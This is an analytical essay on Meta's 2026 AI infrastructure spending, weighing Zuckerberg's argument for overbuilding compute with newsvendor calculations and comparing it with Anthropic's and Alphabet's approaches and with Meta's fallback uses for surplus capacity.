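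On either reading, Zuckerberg was telling staff that progress on agents was slower than Meta had planned for, not that agents would never work. A delay matters a good deal to a company with contracts of this size, but it is much less serious than a product nobody wants.

Zuckerberg was more positive with investors on the call later that July, saying of the lab, "Our trajectory is strong." He had also used the word "trajectory" with staff. His opening remarks promised personal agents soon but did not mention that agent development had fallen short of expectations, which investors learned from a leaked recording. Both statements can be true, since the lab had just released two models and might have been making good progress, but more slowly than he had hoped.

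### What Meta told investors in January

Meta's statements on 28 January 2026, a few weeks after the Hawaii meeting, are the more important comparison for the original decision. Investors learned that day how much Meta planned to spend in 2026 and that none of the new lab's models was out yet. Zuckerberg said that Meta had spent 2025 rebuilding the foundations of its AI program and would start releasing models "over the coming months". Anyone listening could have worked out that Meta was committing the money before the models were out, which is the substance of what he "admitted" in October.

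Zuckerberg was more confident in public than he sounds in the podcast stories. On Meta's main call he said, "I expect our first models will be good," though he thought they would matter more as a sign of how fast the lab was improving. After that, he expected Meta to "steadily push the frontier" during the year. He warned that many of his answers would be "somewhat unfulfilling", and when an analyst later asked how the lab was getting on, he said that "some of the early indicators look positive" but that he had nothing concrete to add.

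Zuckerberg told investors that new products sometimes need "a few iterations" before they catch on, and that he expected "some successes by the end of the year". He later said almost the same thing about Muse, though by October it had become an admission about his median expectation.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley also asked Zuckerberg which opportunities would bring the largest revenue or return over the next three, five and ten years. Zuckerberg named several, including better advertising, subscriptions and shopping, but gave no figures. He later told another analyst that advertising would be by far the main source of growth for the next couple of years, and that anything new would take time to matter by comparison. So investors knew that Meta didn't expect AI products to pay for the data centers any time soon, but they didn't know when it expected them to, and quite possibly Meta didn't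 know either.

Li was the more open of the two about uncertain demand. She spoke of "a very wide range of possible capacity demand over the years to come", and on the follow-up call she said it was premature to be certain how much compute Meta would want. But when an analyst asked why the capex range was so broad, she cited the price and supply of components and the timing and size of new leases, and did not mention uncertainty about how good the models would be.

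Meta's formal warnings add little. The risk factors in a company's annual report are written largely by lawyers and list things that could go wrong, seldom with any odds. Since well before the lab existed, Meta had warned in its reports every year that its AI initiatives might not succeed. That warning protects the company if things go badly, but shareholders couldn't have learned from it what Zuckerberg was asking Wang that winter.

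The private doubts and the public statements do not contradict each other. Zuckerberg told investors he expected a good model but did not promise one, so he could still have had doubts. He may also have seen better results by late January than he had in December. But the two audiences heard different things about failure. By Wang's account, Li said repeatedly in Hawaii that a bad model would be terrible for Meta's finances. On the main January call, she told investors that operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the spending.

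Those statements are compatible because most of the depreciation on a server bought in 2026 falls in later years, when a failure would hurt most. But nobody on that call said how poor models would affect Meta's finances, though shareholders had at least as much reason as Wang to want to know.

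## The argument that building too little is the greater risk

In September 2025, about three months before the Hawaii meeting, Zuckerberg explained on the first episode of *Access*, a technology podcast, why he would spend so much without knowing the odds. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate obviously", but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He gave the example of a company that builds its data centers on the assumption that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will take five years, when it is possible in three. That company would be "out of position" for the technology he thinks will matter most. The sum he named is about the size of the check he described a year later, so he had publicly acknowledged that he might waste that much before he put his question to Wang.

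Zuckerberg made the case in more detail on 29 October 2025, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Forecasts for superintelligence ranged from a few years to seven or longer, and he wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence came later, Meta would use the spare compute to improve its advertising and recommendations. It could also sell some to outside companies, which he said were asking almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity.

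"We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he said on the same call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Shareholders were not persuaded. Republic World's *Zuckerberg Admits AI Boom Could Be a "Bubble"* (2025) reports that the stock fell nearly 8%.

Zuckerberg never laid the argument out formally, but it comes to four premises:

1. Very capable AI may come soon.
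2. If it does, a company that is short of compute will lose a position it can't win back.
3. If it doesn't, the extra capacity loses only part of its value.
4. Meta can survive that loss.

If all four are true, Meta should build more than it expects to need.

### How well the premises hold up

Most people who run AI companies would accept that very capable AI may come soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he had a hunch it was one to three years away. He was much less sure when the customers needed to pay for the data centers would follow. He thought large revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly even five. A company could therefore be right about the technology and still run out of money before the sales came. Zuckerberg's example of three years against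 five leaves out this delay between the technology and the revenue.

Zuckerberg's defenders can answer that even a small chance of superintelligence arriving early can justify building for it, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. That is fair, but the argument then depends on the size of the chance and the price of the insurance, and Zuckerberg gave no figure for either. Reversing his example gives a rough price. Suppose Meta builds for superintelligence in three years, it takes five, and the servers do nothing useful for the two years in between. On Meta's own assumption that a server lasts five and a half years, they would lose 36% of their value in that time, or about $36 billion for every $100 billion of servers.

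Zuckerberg has said the least to defend the claim that a leading position in AI would last. Other people in the industry don't expect one company to take the whole market. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he didn't think AI would be a winner-take-all market "or even close to it". Amodei told Patel he expected three or perhaps four main players, as in cloud computing. Zuckerberg himself said on the October call that he doubted any one company would be the best at every capability, though he thought the best at each would capture a large share of its value. Customers may not stay loyal either. An opinion piece in Observer, *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), argues that several models can do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheaper one.

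Meta's own history also casts doubt on this premise. It went from the failure of Llama 4 to Muse Wonder in 18 months, and rented its rivals' models in the meantime. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that a state-of-the-art model "alone doesn't mean you win", because a company also needs a product, distribution and a good consumer experience. He believes Meta has all of these and most competitors have only one. If he is right, Meta could probably release a model a year late and still reach billions of people.

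But Meta caught up only after buying a great deal of compute, so its recovery doesn't show that a company without it could have done the same. Nor does it show that compute is enough. In July 2026, Kantrowitz said to Bosworth that Meta had the compute and the researchers but still no leading model. Amodei also expects only three or four places because entry is so expensive, and a newcomer with $100 billion would still have to match everything the established companies have learned to do.

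The best defense of the premise is that AI may soon do much of the work of improving AI. The leading company would then improve faster than its rivals, and a company that delayed by two years might never catch up. Anthropic appears to hold a similar view. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's public offering document, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get its models to improve themselves. Zuckerberg gives an early example from Meta in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, an account of the *Access* interview. He describes an agent built on Llama 4 that made improvements to Facebook's algorithm of the kind that would get a mid-level engineer promoted, though he says such changes were still a low percentage of the total. Companies that fell behind have so far been able to catch up, so accepting the premise means betting that the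 next few years will be different.

The main objection to relying on other uses for the extra capacity is that they would lose value just when Meta needed them. Meta would have a lot of spare compute mostly if demand for AI disappointed, and other companies would then be trying to rent out theirs too. Zuckerberg described this himself on *Access*, where he called an AI bubble "quite possible" and compared it to railroads and to the fiber laid for the early internet. He said the builders took on too much debt, and many went out of business when demand failed to appear for a couple of years, leaving somebody else to buy the assets cheaply.

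The story is a strange one for Zuckerberg to tell, because the company that waited does best in it. A company that kept its cash could buy data centers from those that spent theirs. But it gains nothing by waiting if demand arrives on time, and much of what it could buy in a crash would be old chips. Track and fiber last for decades, and buildings and power connections would also keep much of their value, but servers would not. That weakens both the case for waiting and Zuckerberg's plan to grow into whatever Meta overbuilds.

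Zuckerberg had better evidence that Meta could use a modest surplus of compute than a large one. He told analysts that Meta had repeatedly built for what it thought was an aggressive forecast, then found more profitable uses for the compute than it could supply. Li said on the same call that both the lab and the core business wanted more capacity than they had. Advertising could therefore quite likely absorb some extra machines, but it is much less clear that it could absorb $100 billion of them at once.

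His worst case also depends on Meta being able to stop building. That has become harder since October 2025, because Meta would still be bound by the $810 billion of contracts and leases, and unwanted capacity would keep arriving for years.

Zuckerberg's remaining argument is that Meta would survive. "We're not at risk of going out of business," he said, according to Republic World, and he contrasted Meta with smaller labs that could run out of cash if investors lost interest. Given Meta's advertising income, it is easy to believe that the company could lose a couple of hundred billion dollars and stay in business. But that is a low standard, because a company can survive a loss that badly hurts its shareholders, and Li's warnings in Hawaii were about that kind of loss.

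### How much more to build

If this argument is right, Meta should build more than it expects to need, but the argument doesn't settle whether that means one extra site or ten. Economists and operations researchers have a standard way to calculate the amount, called the newsvendor model. It is named after a seller who has to order newspapers each morning before knowing how many customers will come.

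The seller can make two mistakes. Each paper too few costs Cu, the profit on the sale that the seller missed. Each paper too many costs Co, the price paid for it minus anything the seller gets back. Now consider one more paper on top of an order of Q. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand will be no higher than Q. The extra paper goes unsold with probability F(Q), and it finds a buyer with probability 1 − F(Q). It is worth ordering as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the seller should stop at the point where they are equal:

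Cu × (1 − F(Q)) = Co × F(Q)

which rearranges to

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

If a paper costs $1, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day, a missed sale costs $3 and an unsold paper costs $1. The fraction is 3/4, so the seller should order up to the 75th percentile of demand, which is enough to meet demand 75% of the time. If both mistakes cost the same, the fraction is one half and the seller should order the median.

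Suppose, using an invented range, that Meta expects to need between 2 and 10 gigawatts of data centers in some future year, with every amount equally likely. The median is 6 gigawatts, but if a shortage costs three times as much per gigawatt as an excess, Meta should build 8. At Zuckerberg's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, the extra 2 gigawatts would cost $100 billion to $120 billion, so a single assumption about relative costs can justify a check of the size he remembered.

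The resale value of the machines matters just as much. If a gigawatt costs $55 billion and Meta could recover 60% of that on one it didn't need, an excess gigawatt would cost it $22 billion. A gigawatt of shortage, at three times that, would cost $66 billion. If a glut cut the recovery to 20%, the excess cost would double to $44 billion. The fraction would fall from 75% to 60%, and Meta should build 6.8 gigawatts instead of 8.

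The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a shortage must be than an excess to justify a given amount of building. On *Access*, Zuckerberg claimed only that the risk of building too little is "higher". If it is slightly higher, Meta should build slightly more than the median. But on the October call he wanted to be ready for "the most optimistic cases", which sounds more like the 90th or 95th percentile. To justify the 90th, a shortage has to cost nine times as much as an excess, and to justify the 95th, 19 times as much. He may believe that if he thinks a shortage would shut Meta out of the most important technology there is, but it is a much stronger claim than the one he made.

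A company that builds to the 75th percentile of forecast demand should expect to end up with too much capacity three times out of four. So neither idle nor full servers would prove whether Zuckerberg had decided well.

Yesterday's newspaper is worthless, but Meta can use a spare server next year, so an excess of servers is cheaper than an excess of newspapers. A shortage is also cheaper, because Meta can order more servers later or rent capacity from a cloud provider.

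### When nobody knows the demand

The seller in the model knows how likely each level of demand is, usually from sales on hundreds of earlier mornings, while Meta had only what Knight would call an estimate. Two people at Meta could agree on what a shortage and an excess would cost and still order very different amounts because one expected higher demand.

A planner who knows the lowest and highest possible demand, but not the odds, can choose the amount that keeps the worst regret as small as possible. If demand could range from 2 to 10 gigawatts and a shortage costs three times as much per gigawatt as an excess, that amount is again 8. Meta would be 2 gigawatts short at triple cost if demand were 10, or have 6 gigawatts too many at single cost if demand were 2, and either way the regret would be 6 units. Ordering more or less than 8 would raise one of these two regrets above 6.

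This gives a large build without using any probabilities, which seems to support Zuckerberg's argument, but the answer depends too heavily on the top of the range. If somebody persuades the planner that demand could reach 20 gigawatts, the recommended build rises from 8 to 15.5, even if 20 is wildly unlikely. The person with the most optimistic forecast therefore ends up setting the budget. With AI there is hardly any limit to how optimistic a forecast can be, and serious people already talk about revenue in the trillions.

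### Amodei and the risk of ruin

Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of the year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so he would have to order enough compute for $1 trillion in annual revenue while Anthropic was still bringing in about $10 billion a year.

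He said there was "no hedge on earth" that could save the company if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the cost. So he was buying for "hundreds of billions, not trillions" and accepting that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

Amodei does not think that building too much is the worse mistake in general. He gave Patel simplified numbers for an AI company that pays $100 billion a year for compute, using half for research and half to serve customers. The serving half brings in $150 billion, or $3 for each dollar of compute. Being a dollar short of serving compute therefore costs the company $2 in profit, while an unneeded dollar's worth wastes $1. Under the newsvendor formula, the company should build to the 67th percentile of forecast demand,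 or higher if it can put spare machines to good use in research. On his own figures, then, Amodei should lean the same way as Zuckerberg.

He hesitates because the formula treats a loss of $200 billion as exactly twice as bad as a loss of $100 billion. That works for a newspaper seller, who can come back the day after a bad morning, but not for a company that the larger loss would bankrupt, because it wouldn't survive to the good years that were supposed to make up for the bad one. Whether to follow the formula depends on how much a company can lose, and this is the biggest difference between Amodei's position and Zuckerberg's. Meta can cover its losses with its advertising business, while Anthropic pays for compute out of AI revenue and investors' money.

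Amodei spoke harshly of some competitors, whom he didn't name. He had the impression that they "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were committing "$100 billion here or $100 billion there" because it sounded cool. Eight months later, Zuckerberg used similar wording, "like $100 billion, $200 billion." Amodei also said that demand from businesses is less fickle than demand from consumers. Meta has more money than Anthropic, but if he is right, its demand is harder to forecast because Muse is a consumer product.

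Since February, Amodei has committed far more money. By October, Anthropic had at least $518 billion of computing commitments and had to pay roughly 80% of its obligations whether or not it used the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). In November, the company disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

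Amodei's description of the problem has barely changed. "Compute is the deepest business dilemma that the company faces," he told investors on 13 November, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026). With too little compute, Anthropic can't serve its customers or invent new technology, and with too much, "you can financially overextend yourself". He said good profit margins and cash in the bank make the bet less risky.

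He had warned against buying compute for revenue that might never come, and the figures don't really suggest that he ignored his own warning. Payments on the $900.9 billion run to 2045. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is less than Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

The same figures also offer some support for Zuckerberg. Tenfold growth from $10 billion would have put Anthropic at about $68 billion by the end of October, so its revenue grew faster than the rate Amodei had refused to bet on. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If Amodei made a mistake about 2026, it was probably buying too little compute.

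The later years look riskier. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, which is 27% more than its October revenue rate, even before its other expenses. But Observer reports that Anthropic can largely cancel a deal with SpaceX, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. In the newsvendor model, this is like letting the seller return unsold newspapers.

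### Pichai and the paying customers

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, made nearly all of Zuckerberg's argument 14 months before he did. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might have overbuilt by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He said that even if Alphabet did overinvest, the infrastructure would last a long time and the company could use it across its other businesses.

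"For us" matters here, because Google could sell a surplus through its cloud business and Meta had no such outlet.

Pichai has since become more willing to talk about a bust. In November 2025 he told the BBC that the industry can "overshoot", and that if an AI bubble burst, "no company is going to be immune, including us", according to Quartz. But he kept raising the budget. In Google's *Q4 earnings call* in February 2026, he put Alphabet's capex for the year at $175 billion to $185 billion, citing customer demand and the opportunities ahead. Later that month, at a summit in India, he rejected doubts about whether the industry's spending could pay off (Nolan, 2026, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense*). By April he was worried about supply. The notes for his own appearance on Cheeky Pint (2026) describe 2026 as the year of the "supply crunch", with memory chips and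 power as the limits.

By 28 October 2026, Alphabet's spending forecast was $195 billion to $205 billion, with a significant increase expected in 2027. Pichai told analysts to think of the spending as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise", according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. This is milder than his 2024 statement and harder to test, because no single quarter's results could be evidence against it.

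So far he has been right about demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Alphabet was renting extra capacity from other providers. The overbuilding that Sandler asked about has not happened. The spending has still strained Alphabet's finances, because a company has to pay for machines before it can serve the customers waiting for them. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports free cash flow of minus $9.07 billion for the quarter, Alphabet's second negative quarter in a row after none in its previous 22 years as a public company.

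### When rivals follow the same rule

Several AI companies are ordering infrastructure for what may turn out to be the same customers, so one company's order could affect the others, unlike a newspaper seller's order, which has no effect on the seller across the street.

Suppose four companies each expect to need between 2 and 10 gigawatts, and each builds 8 because a shortage would cost three times as much as an excess. Together they have 32 gigawatts. If customers need an average of 6 gigawatts from each company, demand totals 24 gigawatts and the other 8, worth $400 billion to $480 billion at Zuckerberg's price, stand idle. All four companies followed the formula correctly, and a company with spare machines can't rent them to a rival that also has too many.

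Rivals also change the formula's inputs. If everyone overbuilds, rents fall and excess capacity costs more, which is a reason to build less. But a shortage also costs more if a competitor has twice the compute, because the competitor takes the customers and perhaps does the research faster. That is a reason to build more. When Amodei asked what a company would gain by spending $1 trillion a year on compute instead of $300 billion, Patel said it would gain a lot if its competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

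The companies' bets also depend on one another. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Alphabet's October filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, compared with roughly $901 billion for Anthropic and $810 billion for Meta. Adding these totals would be a mistake because Anthropic owes $111.1 billion of its total to Google, and the same data center could appear in both Google's contracts with its suppliers and Anthropic's contract with Google. Part of the customer demand Pichai points to is therefore based on Amodei's forecast of Anthropic's sales. If that forecast is badly wrong, Google could be left with a customer that can't pay and machines it has to rent to someone else.

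In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow down how fast they improve their models. He cited the dangers of the technology, including loss of control and misuse, rather than the cost of compute. But on thezvi's reading of the share offering, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Zuckerberg's reasoning about compute is similar. A company that holds back while its rivals build takes the whole risk of falling behind, but saves its shareholders only its own share of the losses from any glut.

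## What the capacity is worth if the products disappoint

Zuckerberg's case for building more than Meta expects to need depends on the spare capacity keeping much of its value. He has said that if Meta overbuilds, it could use the extra compute to improve its ads and recommendations, sell it to other companies, or slow construction until demand catches up. Meta already does a great deal of the first. It has talked about selling compute for more than a year, but by September 2026 it had announced no plans to lease any.

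### Better ads and recommendations

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose a few ads from an enormous pool. Retrieval systems first cut the pool to a short list. Ranking models then estimate how likely the person is to click on each ad or buy something, and Meta combines that estimate with what the advertiser will pay.

Suppose a shoe shop will pay $20 for a sale and a game developer will pay $4 for an installation. If the model estimates a 1% chance of a shoe sale and a 4% chance of an installation, the shoe ad is worth 20 cents and the game ad 16 cents, so Meta shows the shoe ad. But if the true chance of a shoe sale is only 0.5%, the shoe ad is worth 10 cents and Meta has chosen the less valuable ad, a mistake that a better model makes less often.

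More compute lets Meta train its models on more data, look further back through what each person has watched and clicked, and use larger networks to find patterns in it. On Meta's October 2025 call, Li explained that the company's largest ad models, such as one called GEM, cost too much to run every time a page loads. Meta uses them to teach smaller, faster models, which then choose the ads. It can also use more compute at the moment of choosing. A test model that did so raised conversions on Instagram by more than 2%. (A conversion is a purchase, a sign-up or whatever else the advertiser is after.)

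Meta also redesigned GEM in 2025 so that the same added resources improved performance twice as much as before, according to PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*.

Li reported much bigger gains than 2% on Meta's July 2026 call. Better models of what users want, combined with GEM and other improvements, had produced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. If both figures come from the same comparison, the share of clicks that led to a conversion rose by about 7%. Meta was therefore finding more people who would buy, which matters more to most advertisers than clicks do.

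Meta's ad revenue reached $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (刘, 2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the October earnings call. Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each.

Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the $13 billion increase in ad revenue would have come without the AI spending. Meta said in its October release that AI was already bringing in "substantial incremental advertising revenue", but gave no amount. Li gave several other reasons for the increase, including a better economy, more users and changes in how Meta places ads. Ad revenue had also grown 26% in the third quarter of 2025, so the growth rate stayed the same while quarterly capex rose 80%, from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. The spending may still have helped, since 26% of a larger business is more dollars, and growth might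 have slowed without it.

The conversion figures don't measure how much the capacity adds to Meta's revenue either. An advertiser with a fixed budget may get more sales for the same money, and Meta then earns more only if that advertiser or a competitor spends more. Some buyers would also have bought without seeing the ad.

For a fallback use, the return on the next batch of chips matters more than the return on all the chips so far, and Meta has not published either. The two can be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the servers used for ads adds 3% to ad revenue. At the current rate of about $252 billion a year, that is $7.6 billion. Going from $10 billion of servers to $20 billion would pay for itself in about 16 months. Going from $80 billion to $160 billion would bring in roughly the same extra revenue but take more than ten years to pay off, about twice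 as long as Meta expects servers to last. Yet the whole expansion from $10 billion to $160 billion would appear to pay for itself in about five years, even though the last $80 billion would lose money.

Zuckerberg doesn't think Meta is near that point. In 刘's translation of the October call, he says Meta hasn't found a limit to how much compute can help its existing business. A year earlier he had called that business "compute-starved". The shortage was partly Meta's own choice, because it was giving a lot of its compute to longer-term projects. If the lab's models disappointed, Meta could give some of that compute back to ads, and the first part of it would probably earn a good return.

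The trouble is that a failure at the lab would free a lot of machines at once. Li said in October 2025 that the lab's needs were growing faster than those of any other part of the 2026 budget. Meta would need about 7% more ad revenue every year just to cover the depreciation on $100 billion of surplus machines. Gains like those it reported in July make that target conceivable, but Meta already expects many of those gains from machines it planned to use for ads, so it can't also credit them to the surplus.

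Ads also depend partly on the lab. Meta has begun using Muse models to classify and summarize videos for its recommendations, and it is testing whether Muse Wonder can improve its ad systems on its own. Poor models would slow that work but wouldn't stop it, since Meta made its earlier gains with specialized ad models that work without a frontier model.

### Selling compute or access to models

At Meta's shareholder meeting in May 2026, Zuckerberg said that the companies asking for compute would pay "some premium to what we've bought it at" (Duffy, 2026, *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*). He said Meta had not sold any because it had its own uses for it. On the July call he spoke of "a lot of offers" at "a significant premium".

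He gave no prices and named no bidders. The offers are easy to believe, because a company that needs compute now will pay extra for machines that are already running. But the premium is hard to judge without knowing the length of the contract. A customer might pay well above Meta's costs for two years and then leave, with three and a half years left in the servers' expected life.

On the same call, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked why Meta was buying capacity from other companies if so many wanted to buy Meta's. He wondered whether this was a stopgap, or whether training and inference needed different chips. Zuckerberg didn't choose between those explanations, but said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that Meta would be foolish to sell all its compute for a short-term profit when it could build intelligence with it worth several times as much. He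 also said that a data center earns nothing until it opens.

His answer makes sense. Meta rents machines now because many of its own are not ready, and it pays the market price because it expects to earn more from using them. It turns down offers for its existing machines for the same reason. But this means the offers are for compute Meta can't spare.

In early July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business to sell computing capacity. Investor.bg's *Meta планира облачен бизнес, за да продава изчислителна мощност за изкуствен интелект* relayed that Meta was considering two services. One would host a range of AI models, including Meta's own, and charge developers to use them. The other would rent out raw compute, giving customers machines to run as they liked. On 9 July, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring compute sales (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*).

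A week later, Anthropic emerged as a possible first customer. It had proposed in June to rent up to $10 billion of compute over two years, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*. Anthropic would pay monthly, and either company could end the deal early. Reuters' source said the talks had become complicated because Meta had no business that sold compute, while Duffy's source called the published numbers speculative. Even at the full $10 billion, the deal would bring in $5 billion a year, less than 4% of Meta's planned capex for 2026.

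Since then Meta has concentrated on selling access to its models and agents. In July it was already offering Muse Spark 1.1 to developers through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model for a fee. In September Meta (2026) launched Meta Enterprise Platform, a new business led by CJ Desai, former chief executive of the database company MongoDB. Its first products are the Muse agent, an agent that deals with a business's customers, the Muse API and a coding tool called Muse Code. Meta did not list raw compute among them. It had yet to announce specific plans to lease out its data centers, according to Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*. In its October results release, Meta said it would use its capacity for model training, its core business and new products, and again did not mention renting any of it out.

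Zuckerberg's reason for this order is profit. He told analysts in July that he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly". In October he added that training a model is a large fixed cost, so once Meta has a good model, it should sell as much use of that model as possible.

These sales are still small. Meta most likely counts API revenue in its apps' "other revenue", which was $1.1 billion in the third quarter, less than 2% of the company's total. Most of that came from paid WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions.

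Selling the Muse API and Muse Code is a sensible business plan, but it gives Meta almost no protection if its models are bad, because developers who find Muse disappointing won't pay for either. Meta could still sell raw compute or host other developers' models, but its September announcement included neither.

### How Meta compares with the cloud companies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have the software, sales teams and customer support that Meta would need to rent out its computing capacity. According to Investor.bg's version of a Bloomberg report, they spent decades building their cloud platforms, which now bring in tens of billions of dollars a quarter. If Google's own AI products did badly, its sales staff could offer the freed machines to customers who already keep their data and software on Google's cloud. Meta's sales staff mostly know advertisers, and Zuckerberg admitted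 in July that serving large companies was "a somewhat different muscle" from the one Meta had developed.

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, began renting out chips originally bought for xAI's models without decades of preparation. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million a month from Google, or about $26 billion a year. A customer that rents a whole data center brings its own engineers and software, so it needs little of what Amazon offers a small business. Meta could very likely rent out its capacity in the same way.

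If Meta sold its excess capacity, it would depend on a handful of AI developers, some of them its rivals. Anthropic already rents capacity from Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon. It wants to build its own data centers in the long term, according to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg's plan to sell excess AI compute*, and has hired former Google executives to lead that work. Meta also rents much of the capacity it might want to sell, and can resell that only where its contracts allow.

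### Waiting for demand to catch up

Slowing construction stops the surplus from growing and saves the cash that more servers would have cost, but it doesn't earn anything from the machines Meta already has. How well this works depends on how long Meta has to wait before it needs the surplus.

If Meta has twice the compute it can use profitably and its needs grow 50% a year, it will be able to use all of it in about 20 months. At 20% a year, that would take almost four years, by which time the servers would be more than two-thirds of the way through their expected life. Zuckerberg's worst case, in which Meta has built a couple of years too early, therefore depends on demand still growing quickly.

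Greater efficiency could lengthen the wait. If Meta makes Muse ten times as efficient within a year, as it hopes, and the number of tasks only triples, Muse will need less than a third of the compute it needs now.

Li's plan to secure sites early and buy chips later makes waiting cheaper from 2028 on. It doesn't help with the servers bought for 2026 and 2027, which are the ones that would sit idle if the current products disappointed.

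### Meta's failure or everyone's

The capacity would be worth far more if Meta alone failed. If its models fell behind while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept growing, compute would still be scarce, and Meta would have running machines that its competitors badly wanted. SpaceX's contracts show that capacity bought for one company's models can earn a lot when used for another's. Shareholders would not get the AI business they were promised, but Meta would probably recover most of the money it spent on servers.

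Even then, Meta couldn't count on steady rental income. Anthropic proposed a two-year contract that could be ended early, while some of Meta's own data center leases run for 30 years. Meta would have to find new customers many times over the life of those leases, at whatever the market price was by then.

If businesses and consumers everywhere instead wanted much less AI than the industry expects, the offers to Meta would stop, and some of the companies now making them would compete with it for tenants.

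When Bloomberg reported Meta's cloud plans in July, Meta's shares rose 9.3% in early trading, while those of CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI compute, fell 14% and 17%. Part of the fall may reflect a fear that Meta, a large customer of both, would rent less from them. Still, the prospect of one more seller hurt their shares even while compute was scarce, and in a slump there would be many more sellers.

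The offers Zuckerberg cites are therefore a poor guide to what Meta would get for a surplus. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta could recover 80% of the cost of unwanted servers if only its own models failed, and 20% in a general slump. If a surplus were equally likely to come from either, Meta should expect to recover 50%. If three-quarters of its unwanted servers came from slumps, it should expect 35%. That share seems plausible because a slump would also leave Meta with fewer customers for a good model. Any realistic percentages would put the expected recovery well below what buyers offer during a shortage.

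Advertising is the one use that would hold up reasonably well in an AI slump, because Meta can use the compute itself rather than find buyers for it. A shoe shop will pay for a well-placed ad whether or not people like AI agents. In a slump, ads would therefore be a better fallback than compute sales, up to the point where more chips stop improving them. If the slump spread to the wider economy, advertisers would cut their budgets too.

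Rents could also fall without anybody failing, even while demand is growing. Li expects capacity to stay tight "for the foreseeable future", but Meta and its rivals are all building as fast as they can to end the shortage, and rents will drop if they succeed.

### How chips lose value

An AI chip usually becomes a poor investment well before it breaks, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to power, cool and maintain, which leaves the owner $2. Then a new chip comes out that does twice as much work for the same rent. Customers will pay only $1.50 for the old one, so the owner keeps 50 cents. After another generation like that, the old chip rents for 75 cents, which is less than it costs to run, and the owner loses money by leaving it on.

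Companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers from five years to five and a half, while Amazon shortened that of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Both are accounting estimates, and neither company had yet seen a large fleet of modern AI chips reach that age.

A shortage can keep old chips valuable for longer, since customers who can't get new ones will pay for whatever is running. In May 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic agreed to rent the full computing power of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, which opened in 2024. So an owner can still rent out an entire site of chips well behind the newest generation, but Anthropic made this deal when little else was available. In a slump, customers could rent newer chips at a discount, and Meta's would be among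 the older ones on offer.

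## What failure would cost and who would bear it

Li gave no figure when she warned Wang in Hawaii about the financial effect of a bad model. Meta's accounts allow a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on how many years of spending fail to pay off.

### What a wasted year would do to profit

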